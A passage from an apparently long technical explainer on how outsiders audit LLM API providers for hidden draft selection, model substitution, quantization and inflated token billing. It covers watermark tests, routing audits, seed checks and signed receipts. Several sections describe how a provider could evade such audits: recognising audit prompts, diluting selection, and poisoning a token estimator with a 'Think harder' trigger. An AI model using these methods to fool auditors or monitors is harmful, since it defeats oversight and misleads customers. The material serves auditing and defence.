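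| Cache-Augmented | 150 | under $0.10 | 0.510 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

None of these comes near 0.05, so the tests found no evidence of a watermark. That doesn't rule out a watermark from another family of schemes, and the companies have long since replaced all three models.

After the first version of the study appeared, Google DeepMind added a watermark called SynthID-Text to the Gemini website and app. The Red-Green test detected it on the open model Gemma-7B, even though the scheme works quite differently from the ones the test was designed for. Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with where Google DeepMind had said it was using the watermark. They didn't test the website, where they would have had to collect thousands of replies by hand.

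Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate tests with one in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* They asked the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" before answering, so that the answer always followed the same tokens and the watermark always used the same part of its key. Then they changed the string, measured how the spread of answers shifted, and checked whether the answers to a similar question shifted in the same way. On a scale where 1 means identical shifts, three models scored 0.02 to 0.05 without a watermark and 0.37 to 0.53 with one common Red-Green watermark. For schemes that start from a random place in a key list, they had the model write a few random words first and compared only answers that followed the same words.

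Their proposed defense is to choose among several keys at random for each answer. This brings the scheme closer to the fresh function in the steganography proof, but the provider's detector then has to try every key and becomes slightly less reliable. A handful of keys isn't enough, since Gloaguen and colleagues still detected Red-Green watermarks that rotated among three.

The Red-Green test should also work on WaterMax. When drafts differ only in the fruit, each fruit's score depends on the key and the repeated digits, so the fruit chosen most often would change with the digit but not with the verb.

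A watermark that evades all such tests is possible in theory. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses a definition much like Hopper and colleagues', in which no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the plain one. Gloaguen and colleagues judged that the best-known scheme with such a guarantee was not yet practical. They built a simpler watermark on similar ideas, which was harder to find but also weaker.

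In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of checking, without the provider's key, whether a given text carries a known kind of watermark. Their method could help an outsider verify a watermark that a provider has announced.

### Detecting that part of a distribution is missing

A hidden check can be hard to find even without a key if it follows a complicated rule that nobody outside has guessed. Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called truncation testing, in which a tester must decide whether data come from a known distribution or from the same distribution with an unknown part removed. Rejection sampling with no cap on attempts removes part of a distribution in exactly this way.

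De, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation*, work out how the number of samples needed to detect a selection rule depends on the rule's complexity. In their simplest case, each sample is a string of n fair coin flips, written as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so n is the number of dimensions, not the number of drafts. The rule computes a polynomial of the flips and keeps the string if the result is zero or more. The polynomial's degree d is the largest number of flips multiplied together in any one term. With degree 1, each flip adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. With degree 2, pairs of flips can also matter, so a rule could favor strings in which two particular flips agree.

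Trying every possible polynomial would take on the order of n^d samples and an impractical amount of computing. De and colleagues' method needs only about n^(d/2), the square root of that, and it runs efficiently:

1. For each sample, compute the product of every group of up to d flips. With n = 100 and d = 2, that gives 100 single flips and 4,950 pairs.
2. Note that without truncation, every one of these products averages zero. De and colleagues prove that with truncation, the squares of the true averages add up to at least some amount that depends on d but not on n.
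3. Estimate that sum of squares from two separate batches of T samples. Average each product within each batch, multiply the two averages together, and add up the results over all the products.

Using separate batches keeps the estimate centered on zero when nothing is missing, because chance errors in one batch are unrelated to those in the other. There are about n^d products, so the noise in the estimate is about n^(d/2)/T. Once T is on the order of n^(d/2), the signal can be distinguished from the noise.

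Pooling makes detection efficient. Suppose a rule keeps strings of 101 flips with more heads than tails. Each flip in the kept strings is heads about 54% of the time. To detect that shift with 80% power, a tester would need over 1,200 strings when looking at only one flip per string, but about 80 strings when pooling all 101 flips.

De and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No test, however much computing it uses, can succeed on every degree-d rule with fewer than about n^(d/2) samples, even when the coins are fair and the rules keep about half of the strings. For n = 100, that is roughly 10 samples for degree 1, 100 for degree 2 and 10,000 for degree 4, ignoring constant factors that the theory doesn't specify. If the rule removes only a small share ε of the probability, the method needs about 1/ε² times as many samples.

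If a selection rule can be arbitrarily complex, detecting it from outputs alone is hopeless. A rule that kept a random half of all strings of 100 coin flips would be undetectable until strings began to repeat, which would take around a quadrillion samples. A rule that uses a fixed pseudorandom function to choose which long answers to keep is hard to detect for the same reason.

A rule that depends on only a few dimensions is much easier to detect. In *Testing Junta Truncation*, He and Nadimpalli (2023) study rules that depend on k of the n flips. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, their bound is on the order of 40 samples, before constants, while the general bound for degree 3 would be about 32,000. They also point out that detecting truncation can take far fewer samples than learning the rule. When the part that remains has a certain kind of regular shape, such as a convex one, the samples needed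 for detection grow at most in proportion to n, but the best known methods for learning the shape need vastly more.

### What the theory suggests about hidden scorers

These results suggest that the number of queries an auditor needs depends on how complicated the hidden scorer is, as well as on how strongly the service selects. A check for one banned phrase resembles a rule with few dimensions. A reward model that adds up many small preferences resembles a degree-1 rule. A reward model that rewards jokes only in short answers to casual questions involves interactions, which take many more queries to find unless the auditor can guess where to look.

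Pooling features should make selection by ordinary reward models easier to detect. Suppose a scorer gives equal weight to 100 independent features of the text. Under best-of-4, an auditor who knew the base averages would need about 740 answers to detect the shift in any one feature, but only about 50 if they combined all 100 as De and colleagues do. Real features are correlated (longer answers tend to contain more lists, for example), so the reduction would be smaller.

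The bounds don't carry over to text. De and colleagues assume that the tester knows the original distribution exactly and that the dimensions are independent and identically distributed. An auditor of a closed model doesn't know the base distribution, and each word in an answer depends on the ones before it. It is also unclear what the dimensions would be. They could be tokens, stylistic features or the model's internal numbers, and a rule that is simple in one description may be very complicated in another. Best-of-n also differs from truncation because it makes low-scoring answers rarer without necessarily removing them.

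The lower bound may also be too pessimistic for audits. It applies to a tester who must handle every degree-d rule and has no control over the samples, which come from one fixed distribution. An auditor can choose the prompts, and a prompt with two likely answers that differ in only one respect reduces the problem to one dimension.

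## Telling selection apart from other causes

Even solid evidence that a service's answers differ from the model's own doesn't show that the service discarded drafts. The provider may have retrained the model, added a hidden instruction, stored the weights at lower precision or sent some requests to another model. An auditor who has only text collected at one fixed setting can't distinguish selection from these other causes, because some ordinary model could produce exactly the same distribution of answers without selection.

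### An ordinary model could write the same text

The argument rests on the chain rule of probability, which *Large Language Models* (2026) states for sequences of tokens:

P(y₁, …, y_L) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This holds for every distribution over finite answers, including the distribution of answers from a best-of-n service. The probability of the next token is the probability that an answer begins with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the probability that it begins with the text so far. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses these ratios to recover next-token probabilities from a system that produces only complete outputs.

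In the earlier two-part question, generating four replies and selecting one whose parts match, if there is one, raises the share of yes-yes and no-no answers from 50% to 94%. An ordinary model would produce the same share if it chose yes or no with equal probability for the first part and then repeated that answer 94% of the time. Each possible reply has the same probability under both systems, so any test of the text flags both equally often. A test that wrongly flags the ordinary model 5% of the time will therefore detect the selecting service only 5% of the time.

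An auditor with a reference model can prove that the service isn't simply running that model, but can't tell from the text whether the provider changed the model or chose among its drafts.

### What the argument assumes

The argument only works if some model can compute the required next-token probabilities, which isn't always realistic. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a large number followed by its two prime factors, which is easy to produce as a whole but hard to produce in order. A program can pick the primes first, multiply them and then write everything down, but a language model that writes the number first has to factor it. If factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, the output of any efficient next-token model will barely overlap with the program's.

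Rejection sampling raises a milder version of this problem. It conditions the model's answers on passing a check, and *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that exact conditioning on complete answers can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. But this is of little use to an auditor, because best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely. A service that draws 16 drafts still won't be able to factor huge numbers. On a puzzle that the model solves 20% of the time, five attempts would raise the success rate to 67%, but a better-trained model could plausibly reach that rate in one attempt.

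The assumption of one fixed setting is much easier to challenge. One ordinary model can match a selecting service at any single setting, but usually not at several. The length-limit test relies on this, and changing the temperature is another check. For an ordinary model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two first words.

In the earlier herbal tea example, the model opens with "Yes" and "No" equally often, and best-of-2 selection raises the share of "No" to 75%. A retrained model could also open with "No" 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, its odds would become 9 to 1, or 90%. The selecting service's drafts would still be evenly split, so it would stay at 75%. About 100 replies at each temperature are enough to detect a rise from 75% to 90% with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The test works only if the service applies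 the temperature setting and doesn't use hidden reasoning, which would affect the first visible word. A real scorer's ratings also depend on the explanation after the first word, which also changes with temperature, so the selecting service might not stay at exactly 75%.

Finally, the chain rule applies only to the text. A retrained model discards no drafts, so it doesn't cause the delays or extra token use that selection can.

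### Models trained to imitate best-of-n

Developers have a good reason to build the ordinary model that the argument describes. Best-of-n generates n drafts for every request, whereas a model trained to give the same answers needs only one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the extra computation during training instead of for every input.

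*BOND*, from Google DeepMind, shows how close training and selection are in theory. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the model to maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

where a smaller β lets the model move further. The best-of-n distribution turns out to be the exact optimum of this objective when β = 1/(n − 1) and the reward has a particular form. Apart from a correction for repeated drafts, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to β = 1/15. With the scorer's raw scores as the reward, the optimum is a somewhat different distribution.

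*BOND* trained a text summarizer to imitate best-of-8, which brought its answers closer to the real best-of-8 distribution. Developers can also imitate a large n in small steps. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so five rounds are equivalent to best-of-32.

In practice, models fine-tuned to imitate best-of-n don't match it perfectly. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared real best-of-n with four methods of fine-tuning GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. Real best-of-n gave the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. The paper's own method came closest, with half of the results on the frontier of best trade-offs among the fine-tuned models. The most obvious approach, fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n selects, did poorly. To use the remaining gap, an auditor would need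 to know what real best-of-n with the provider's scorer would return, which outsiders don't know.

Evidence of retraining doesn't rule out selection, because a provider can do both. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning Gemma 2B on the best of 16 answers to math problems, then measuring its accuracy with best-of-n still in use.

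### Seven rival causes

The table lists what an auditor should expect from each rival cause and which change of conditions helps separate it from selection.

| Cause | What the answers look like | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A shift that is the same at every output limit | Halve the temperature; the odds between first words should square |
| Hidden system prompt | A shift in tone or content from the first word | Cap the output at one token; the shift should remain. The reported prompt may also be longer than the one sent |
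| Quantization | Many small differences with no consistent preference | Compare with a local copy at lower precision; the differences should shrink |
| Changed decoding settings | More or less variety, or missing unlikely words | Request explicit settings; one temperature should fit every prompt |
| Steering | Much like fine-tuning, often around one theme | Cap the output at one token; the shift should remain |
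| Caching | The same reply, word for word | Add a fresh random string to each prompt; the repeats should stop |
| Routing | Two kinds of answers, possibly in bursts | Ask for random strings or obscure facts; the differences should remain |

Some of these causes are hard to tell apart. Developers can train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights, a technique called context distillation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers gave a 52-billion-parameter model a prompt, stored the log-probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, and fine-tuned models to match them without the prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the model learns from answers that a prompted model wrote. Testing the text may never distinguish such a model from one with a hidden prompt. An auditor looking for selection doesn't need to tell them apart,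 because both use ordinary sampling and the first word shouldn't depend on the output limit in either case.

Selection is harder to tell apart from decoding settings. Wang and colleagues prove that changing the temperature of whole answers is equivalent to adding the model's own log-probability to the reward. Selection by the model's own confidence can therefore look like a low temperature, as it does in API-TAIL. For this kind of selection, the delay before the first token is probably better evidence than the text.

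Quantization can change a model's outputs substantially. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3 models by asking them for 16 random coin flips. Using a threshold that few 16-bit replies crossed, the test flagged as unusual 35% of the 4-bit replies from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 74% from the 1.7-billion model and 100% from the 4-billion model. The same method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of commercial providers serving the same open-weight models, including some pairs that advertised the same precision. If honest hosts differ this often, a mismatch with one reference copy is weak evidence of selection.

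### Routing as a worked case

That coin-flip test is part of IRIS, an audit for gateways, which resell access to many models. A dishonest gateway might send a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. If the claimed model's replies have the distribution P and the substitute's have the distribution R, the customer receives the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εR

IRIS prompts the service for random digits, numbers or coin flips, which bring out each model's biases. A classifier trained on labeled replies scores how unusual each reply would be for the claimed model, and any reply that scores above a threshold counts as a tell. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's replies and 65% of the substitute's are tells. If 23% of a gateway's replies are tells, the estimate of ε, the share of replies that come from the substitute, is (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 30%.

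The auditor fixes the number of requests before sending any to the suspect gateway. If the claimed model almost never produces a tell, one tell is enough for an alarm. To miss the substitute with probability at most δ, the auditor then needs about

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests, where q is the substitute's tell rate. With q = 0.5, finding a 10% diversion 95% of the time takes 60 requests. If honest replies also produce tells fairly often, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, and halving the diverted share quadruples the cost.

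The main test used 17 models on OpenRouter, which gave 272 pairs of claimed and substitute models. IRIS could separate 218 of these pairs well enough to audit them. The researchers mixed the replies themselves, so they knew the true share that came from the substitute. With 30% of requests diverted and 80 requests per audit, IRIS raised an alarm 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and its estimate of ε was typically off by about 0.04. The detection rate was 78% when the classifier had never seen the substitute, and 30% when only 10% of requests were diverted.

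Setting the budget in advance worked less well. In a separate check with a target of 90% power, average power was 73%, and only 18% of the usable pairs reached the target. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration sets, which had about 33 replies per pair. An auditor using the method should collect many more replies before relying on the calculated budget.

IRIS is designed to ignore temperature changes, and it can barely tell neighboring temperatures apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.58. It flagged a small temperature change in 8% of audits and a different model in 78%. A temperature of 0 was still easy to spot, because the model kept repeating one string. But IRIS also flagged a change in reasoning effort in 61% of audits, so an alarm doesn't prove that a different model answered.

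Selection can also look like routing. If a model splits evenly between "Yes" and "No", best-of-2 selection that favors "No" returns "No" 75% of the time. A gateway that sends half of all requests to that model and half to one that always says "No" gives the same result. Changing the temperature wouldn't distinguish them, because both would stay at 75%. Capping the output at one token could, because the gateway would stay at 75% while the selecting service would fall back toward 50%, as long as its scorer has no preference between the bare words.

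Random strings also help, because a scorer that rates helpfulness should give different series of coin flips about the same score. A difference on this task therefore suggests another model, different settings or lower precision rather than selection. One exception is a scorer that ranks drafts by the model's own confidence, which would favor the most predictable strings.

Questions about obscure facts may work even better. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask a model for numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge and keep the questions that it reliably answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. They then check whether the suspect service gives the same answers. On 16 commercial endpoints, this method caught all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a cheaper price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls with no substitution. In simulations that diverted 15%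 of requests to another model, it detected the diversion 95% of the time.

KBF also caught all 60 substitutions, with no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution, when Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and other deployment settings for five models. They rate IRIS as not robust to this kind of variation. Selection cannot change a number that is the same in every draft. A service that passes KBF but gives unusual answers to ordinary questions is therefore probably running the right model with something added, such as a hidden prompt, steering, light retraining or selection.

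The order of the replies can also help distinguish selection from rerouting. A gateway may move whole sessions to another model, which makes unusual replies come in bursts. Selection acts on each request separately and shouldn't produce bursts unless the provider switches it on and off. But bursts make the statistics less reliable. When simulated diversions came in runs of about 16 requests, IRIS's power fell from 100% to 77%, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only 35% of the time.

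### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

A steered model looks like a retrained one from outside, but some models can learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models to detect whether someone had added a vector to their internal activations and to identify the concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections for concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. Before fine-tuning, it detected only 7.9%, and none of the other models did much better.

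Training a model to detect vectors in its activations doesn't help someone who can only send requests, because it requires access to the weights and activations. An outsider who trains a copy learns nothing about the model on the provider's server. Asking the untrained model directly is nearly useless, as the figures from before the training show. Even a trained model recognized only vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training. For vectors computed by methods that gave quite different directions, the detection rate was 9% or less.

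Training the models to detect steering didn't make them less susceptible to it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward wrong answers, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. A provider might therefore be able to steer a model's reports about whether it is being steered. Even accurate reports wouldn't reveal output selection, which happens after the model has finished writing and leaves its activations unchanged.

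### A worked diagnosis

In this hypothetical example, whose numbers are all invented, a provider hosts an open-weight model with reasoning turned off. The auditor has a local copy of the model, has confirmed that the service applies its temperature setting, and sends the question about herbal tea.

At full length, the service opens with "No" in 150 of 200 replies, compared with 100 of 200 from the local copy. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap. Caching is an unlikely cause because the replies differ in wording. A changed temperature can't explain the gap, because two equally likely words remain equally likely at any temperature. Quantization could tip an exact tie, but the auditor finds the same preference for cautious openings on several other health questions, and there is no reason to expect rounding errors to favor caution. Fine-tuning, a hidden prompt, steering, routing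 and selection all remain possible causes.

The auditor then caps the output at one token, and "No" appears in 102 of 200 replies. Fine-tuning, a hidden prompt, steering and ordinary routing should all have kept the share near 75%, so the share seems to depend on the rest of the answer. The provider might be selecting among drafts, replacing some finished answers or having a second model rewrite them. It might also be telling the model its output limit or sending requests with low limits to a different model, neither of which involves discarding a draft.

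With streaming on, the auditor compares requests that call for short and long answers. The first piece of text arrives 0.02 seconds later for each extra token in the answer, which is about the time the model needs to write one. The service is evidently holding back each answer until it is complete. Selection would cause this delay, but so would a filter that checks a single draft before releasing it. A provider that uses such a filter and also tells the model its output limit could have produced all the results so far without discarding any drafts.

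Repeating the tea question 200 times produces a single cluster of delays, in which each extra token in the returned answer adds only about 0.01 seconds. That is half the usual time per token, as the earlier timing comparison predicts for two drafts written in parallel. A filter on a single draft would add the full 0.02 seconds per token, and a retry loop would usually produce more than one cluster. Best-of-2 with a scorer that always prefers "No" would also return "No" 75% of the time, which matches the observed answers.

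Best-of-2 is now the leading explanation, but the auditor can't be sure how many drafts there were. Four drafts with a scorer that only leans toward "No" could also give 75%. If that scorer also favored longer answers, the returned draft would be the longest more than a quarter of the time, which could bring the delay per token up to 0.01 seconds. A second model that rewrites each answer could produce similar delays if its version's length depended only loosely on the original's. The auditor also doesn't know whether the scorer rewards caution or some other feature that cautious answers share, or whether the claimed model wrote both drafts. KBF's questions would help with that last point, because a different model would probably get some of the obscure facts wrong in its own way, and some of its answers might reach the auditor.

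## What to do when the provider may be evading the audit

The tests so far work only if the service treats an auditor's requests like everyone else's. But audit requests often look unusual, because few customers ask the same question 200 times, cap an answer at one token or start a prompt with random letters. A provider that wants to keep its selection secret can look for such requests and switch the selection layer off only for them.

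### How a provider can recognize an audit

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model could evade an audit. The provider checks whether each prompt is identical or similar in meaning to a known test prompt. It sends matches to the genuine model and other prompts to the cheaper one. It can also watch for repeated prompts and substitute less often when they appear.

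Hidden best-of-n should be even easier to switch off than a substitute model, because the genuine model is already running and the provider only has to return its first output.

Providers can also withdraw the information a test needs. Researchers showed that outsiders could reconstruct a model's full token scores by adjusting the bias on chosen tokens, and several major providers then removed or restricted the ability to adjust these biases. They had a good reason, since the scores help competitors copy a model, but the change also took a useful tool away from auditors.

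### What dilution costs the auditor

A provider that can't recognize auditors can instead apply the layer to a random fraction ε of all requests. The average shift then shrinks to ε times its full size, so an auditor needs 1/ε² times as many answers to detect it.

The table shows this for best-of-4 and a feature that has a correlation of 0.2 with the hidden score. The last column covers a different kind of evidence, a sign that appears whenever the layer acts and never in honest service.

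| Share of requests with selection | Answers per side to detect the shift | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 370 | 1 |
| 50% | 1,480 | 5 |
| 10% | 37,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 3.7 million | 299 |

The numbers in the last column grow only in proportion to 1/ε, as they do for IRIS when the claimed model almost never produces a tell. If a provider may be diluting, an auditor should therefore look for signs that honest service can't explain, such as a usage record that lists two attempts. Few signs are this clear, and if one appears in only a tenth of the affected requests, the auditor needs about ten times as many requests.

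Dilution also weakens the test for an answer missing from 59 draws. If the service lets a tenth of its requests through unchecked, an answer with a base probability of 5% appears 0.5% of the time, and the test's power falls from 100% to 74%. If it lets half through, the power falls to 22%.

Cai and colleagues measured how dilution affects Model Equality Testing, using two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, which was also its false-alarm rate, so the test was no better than guessing.

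Dilution also makes selection less useful to a company that wants its model to seem better, since improving one answer in a hundred gains it little. But a company that wants to suppress one subject can leave all other traffic alone and still achieve its goal. If the auditor can guess the subject, asking about it brings ε back close to 1.

### Looking like an ordinary customer

An auditor can make the requests harder to spot by using natural prompts, sending each prompt only once (as the Rank-based Uniformity Test does), and spreading the requests over many accounts and several weeks.

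The length-limit test can work this way too. The auditor writes several hundred different yes-or-no questions instead of repeating the one about herbal tea, and sends each once, choosing at random whether to cap the answer at one token. Suppose the model's own chance of opening with "No" is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, and the service chooses between two drafts using a scorer that always ranks "No" higher. Overall, "No" would open 50% of answers with the cap and 67% without it. Detecting that difference takes about 140 questions at each limit, compared with 58 replies when repeating one evenly split question.

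Disguising the audit rules out other tests. An auditor who sends each prompt only once can't check whether a refusal recurs, track a near-tie between two tokens, or compare delays among answers to the same prompt. One-token caps are also still somewhat unusual, although programs that sort text into categories use them.

The provider may also evade an audit by linking new accounts that behave alike, or by applying the selection layer only to customers with a long history. Conversations that real customers saved and later donated would avoid this problem, because nobody was auditing when the customers sent the prompts. If the model is open-weight, the auditor could later run the same prompts through a local copy. However, donated conversations raise privacy problems and often come from apps with unknown system prompts and settings.

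An auditor can also send two batches of prompts, one that looks like an audit and one that looks like ordinary use. If the time to the first token increases with answer length in the ordinary-looking batch but not in the audit-like batch, the service is treating the two differently. Stored answers to well-known test prompts could also cause this difference, so the audit-like batch should use new prompts written in the style of a test. If both batches give the same result, the provider may have recognized both as part of an audit.

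### What a bill can show

An ordinary bill is not evidence of honest service, because the provider decides what to charge for. If it absorbs the cost of three extra drafts or includes that cost in its general prices, the bill will look the same as it would without selection.

An unexpectedly high token bill is stronger evidence of hidden drafts when reasoning is off. If a 300-token answer is then billed as 1,200 output tokens, the customer has good reason to ask about the other 900. When reasoning is on, the provider can count extra drafts as reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini with 2,950 output tokens, of which only 326 were in the visible answer. The other 2,624 could have been one long line of thought or several shorter attempts.

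Sun and colleagues use "token inflation" to mean raising the number of hidden tokens to charge more, without necessarily improving the answer. The provider might report tokens that don't exist or make the model write padding. "Call inflation" is the equivalent in agent services, where several models and tools work on one task. The provider might split the task into needlessly small calls, repeat queries, run unnecessary tools, or bill for calls that never happened.

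Repeated queries most closely resemble hidden best-of-n. A service might ask a model the same question four times and keep one answer. Whether the three extra calls count as inflation depends on whether they improved the answer.

Sun and colleagues propose token auditing and call auditing, which would check whether the reported amounts are plausible for the task and the answer. This is hard because reasoning length varies widely. They trained small neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 had used, and the predictions were within 25% of the true number only 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the subject.

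Wang and colleagues did better with PALACE, a language model trained to estimate the hidden count from the prompt and the visible answer. In one test, about 64% of its estimates were within 33% of the truth. Estimates that rough might expose a provider that bills for four full drafts, but would probably not reveal a retry on one request in ten, which adds only about 10% to the total.

PALACE also learns from examples the provider supplies. If those examples came from a service that already billed for four drafts, PALACE would learn to treat the fourfold count as normal.

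### Why the provider's own records are not enough

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider against three token audits from the research literature. They showed what a provider could do, but did not accuse any company of doing it.

The first audit, CoIn, has the provider divide its hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commit to them with a hash tree, a set of digital fingerprints that lets the provider reveal individual blocks later but not change them. The auditor samples some blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the answer. Hoque and colleagues pasted in extra copies of the whole reasoning before committing to it. The copies were as relevant as the originals, so CoIn accepted them. In the most permissive setting they studied, this inflated hidden reasoning use by 1,469% on average, enough to turn an honest charge of $100 into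 about $1,569.

An auditor can reject exact duplicates, but Hoque and colleagues evaded that check by adding a few tokens to each copy and still reached 687%.

One attack defeated PALACE by corrupting its training data. In about 5% of the training examples, the attack added "Think harder" to the start of the answer and raised the reported token count. PALACE then overestimated the amount of reasoning behind almost any answer that began with that phrase, by 247% on average.

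In the third audit, the customer can read all the reasoning. Only the token count is in doubt, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues overstated every tenth request by 10,000 tokens and understated the rest by 41 tokens each. Over 1,000 requests, this inflated the total by 51% without setting off the alarm.

The underlying problem has been called a "trust paradox", since the auditor has to rely on records that the provider has the strongest reason to falsify. One defense that helps is to choose the scoring model only after the provider has committed to its blocks. When CoIn's auditor did this, the share of invented blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. But the auditor was still checking only whether the text was plausible, not whether the model wrote it while answering the request.

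A provider that hides output selection has an incentive to report less work than it did, while these audits check for reports that are too high. If it generated three drafts and left them out of the record, the omission would make the provider look more honest about billing.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

An auditor gets much stronger evidence if only one answer is acceptable. A starting number, called the seed, determines every random number that sampling software draws. *DiFR* uses this to check answers token by token.

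Most current software samples by adding a random amount to each token's score and choosing the highest total. In the Australian example, the log-probabilities are −0.22 for Canberra, −1.90 for Sydney and −3.00 for Melbourne. If the seed produces random amounts of 0.10, 2.00 and 0.50, the totals at a temperature of 1 are −0.12, 0.10 and −2.50. The service should therefore return Sydney, even though Canberra has a much higher probability.

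The auditor runs the service's answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures how far each returned token's score falls below the highest score. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the service and the trusted copy sometimes choose different tokens, but more than 98% of tokens matched in the tests. For two of the three models, the auditor could detect a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens.

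*DiFR* did not test its method on a service that discards drafts, so the method's use against hidden selection is an inference. A service needs four sets of random numbers to write four different drafts, and only one set can come from the auditor's seed. A best-of-4 service would return the draft from that seed about a quarter of the time, so the chance that three long answers would all match the seed is about 1.6%.

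If the provider uses a retry loop, its answer would still match the one the auditor generates from the same seed whenever the first draft passed the provider's check. If 95% of first drafts pass, the auditor needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. When there is a mismatch, the auditor could see from the generated answer roughly how the rejected draft began, up to the point where rounding differences made the two diverge.

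This check requires no knowledge of the scorer. It should also expose the two-draw scheme with a secret function, which no practical test of the text alone can detect.

The seed has to be fixed before the service generates anything. A provider that chooses the seed and reports it afterward can generate four drafts with four seeds, pick a favorite and report the seed that produced it, so every answer would pass.

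A provider could also switch off selection whenever a request includes a seed. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover all traffic. For example, the provider could commit in advance to a secret number for each request, and the customer could add another number when sending the prompt. The seed would depend on both, so neither side could choose it, and an auditor could check any request later.

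*DiFR* also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It doesn't need a seed at temperature 0, but a provider could behave honestly at that setting and not at others. The provider would also have little to select from at temperature 0, because the drafts would be almost identical.

A second method in the same work compares compressed records of the model's internal activations. It can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens without a shared seed, but it wouldn't reveal selection, because the returned draft came from the model and its activations would be correct.

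### Trusted hardware and signed receipts

A provider of a closed model could use a trusted execution environment to prove what it ran without publishing the weights. This is a protected part of a processor that keeps the machine's owner from altering the program inside, and it can sign a statement that identifies the program and the weights. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%.

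Customers would then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider. The signature would also be useless to them without published serving software and a way to check the fingerprint of the weights.

Even a genuine signature covers only what happens inside the protected area. If the program there writes four drafts and picks one, anyone who can read its code will see that. But if it writes only one, the provider can run it four times and choose among the four validly signed answers outside. Cai and colleagues did not test this, but an ordinary signature does not prevent it. A better design would accept each request only once, even after a restart, so that the provider had no other answers to choose from. It would also encrypt the answer so that only the customer, and not the provider, could read and judge it.

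Signed token counts have a similar gap. Hoque and colleagues suggest a protected meter that counts tokens and issues a receipt. This works for visible text, but a provider could feed the meter invented reasoning and get a valid receipt for text that the model never wrote while answering. Drafts that bypassed the meter would have no receipt.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller receipt system, TokenProv, for agent services with three separate parties: the software that decides which calls to make, the broker that routes them, and the provider that runs the model. The two parties to each handoff both sign it, and every call the provider accepts must match exactly one receipt on the bill. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it with validly signed records and changed throughput by no more than about 7% in either direction.

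TokenProv's guarantee covers only the signed record. Du and colleagues point out that a correctly billed job may still contain redundant calls. When the agent software and the broker colluded to hide an execution, TokenProv accepted the result in all 500 trials. It did the same when all three parties agreed on a consistent false record. A company that sells its own model through its own app fills all three roles, so no independent party has a copy of the record to check against the company's.

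Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That is too high for everyday traffic but could be acceptable for spot checks. Some earlier systems were far slower, and one took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

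A proof of this kind would expose a reseller that swapped in another model, but it would not by itself expose best-of-n, because the provider could generate four responses and prove only the one it returned. To detect that, the proof would also have to cover the sampling step, with a seed fixed in advance.

### Evaluators inside the company

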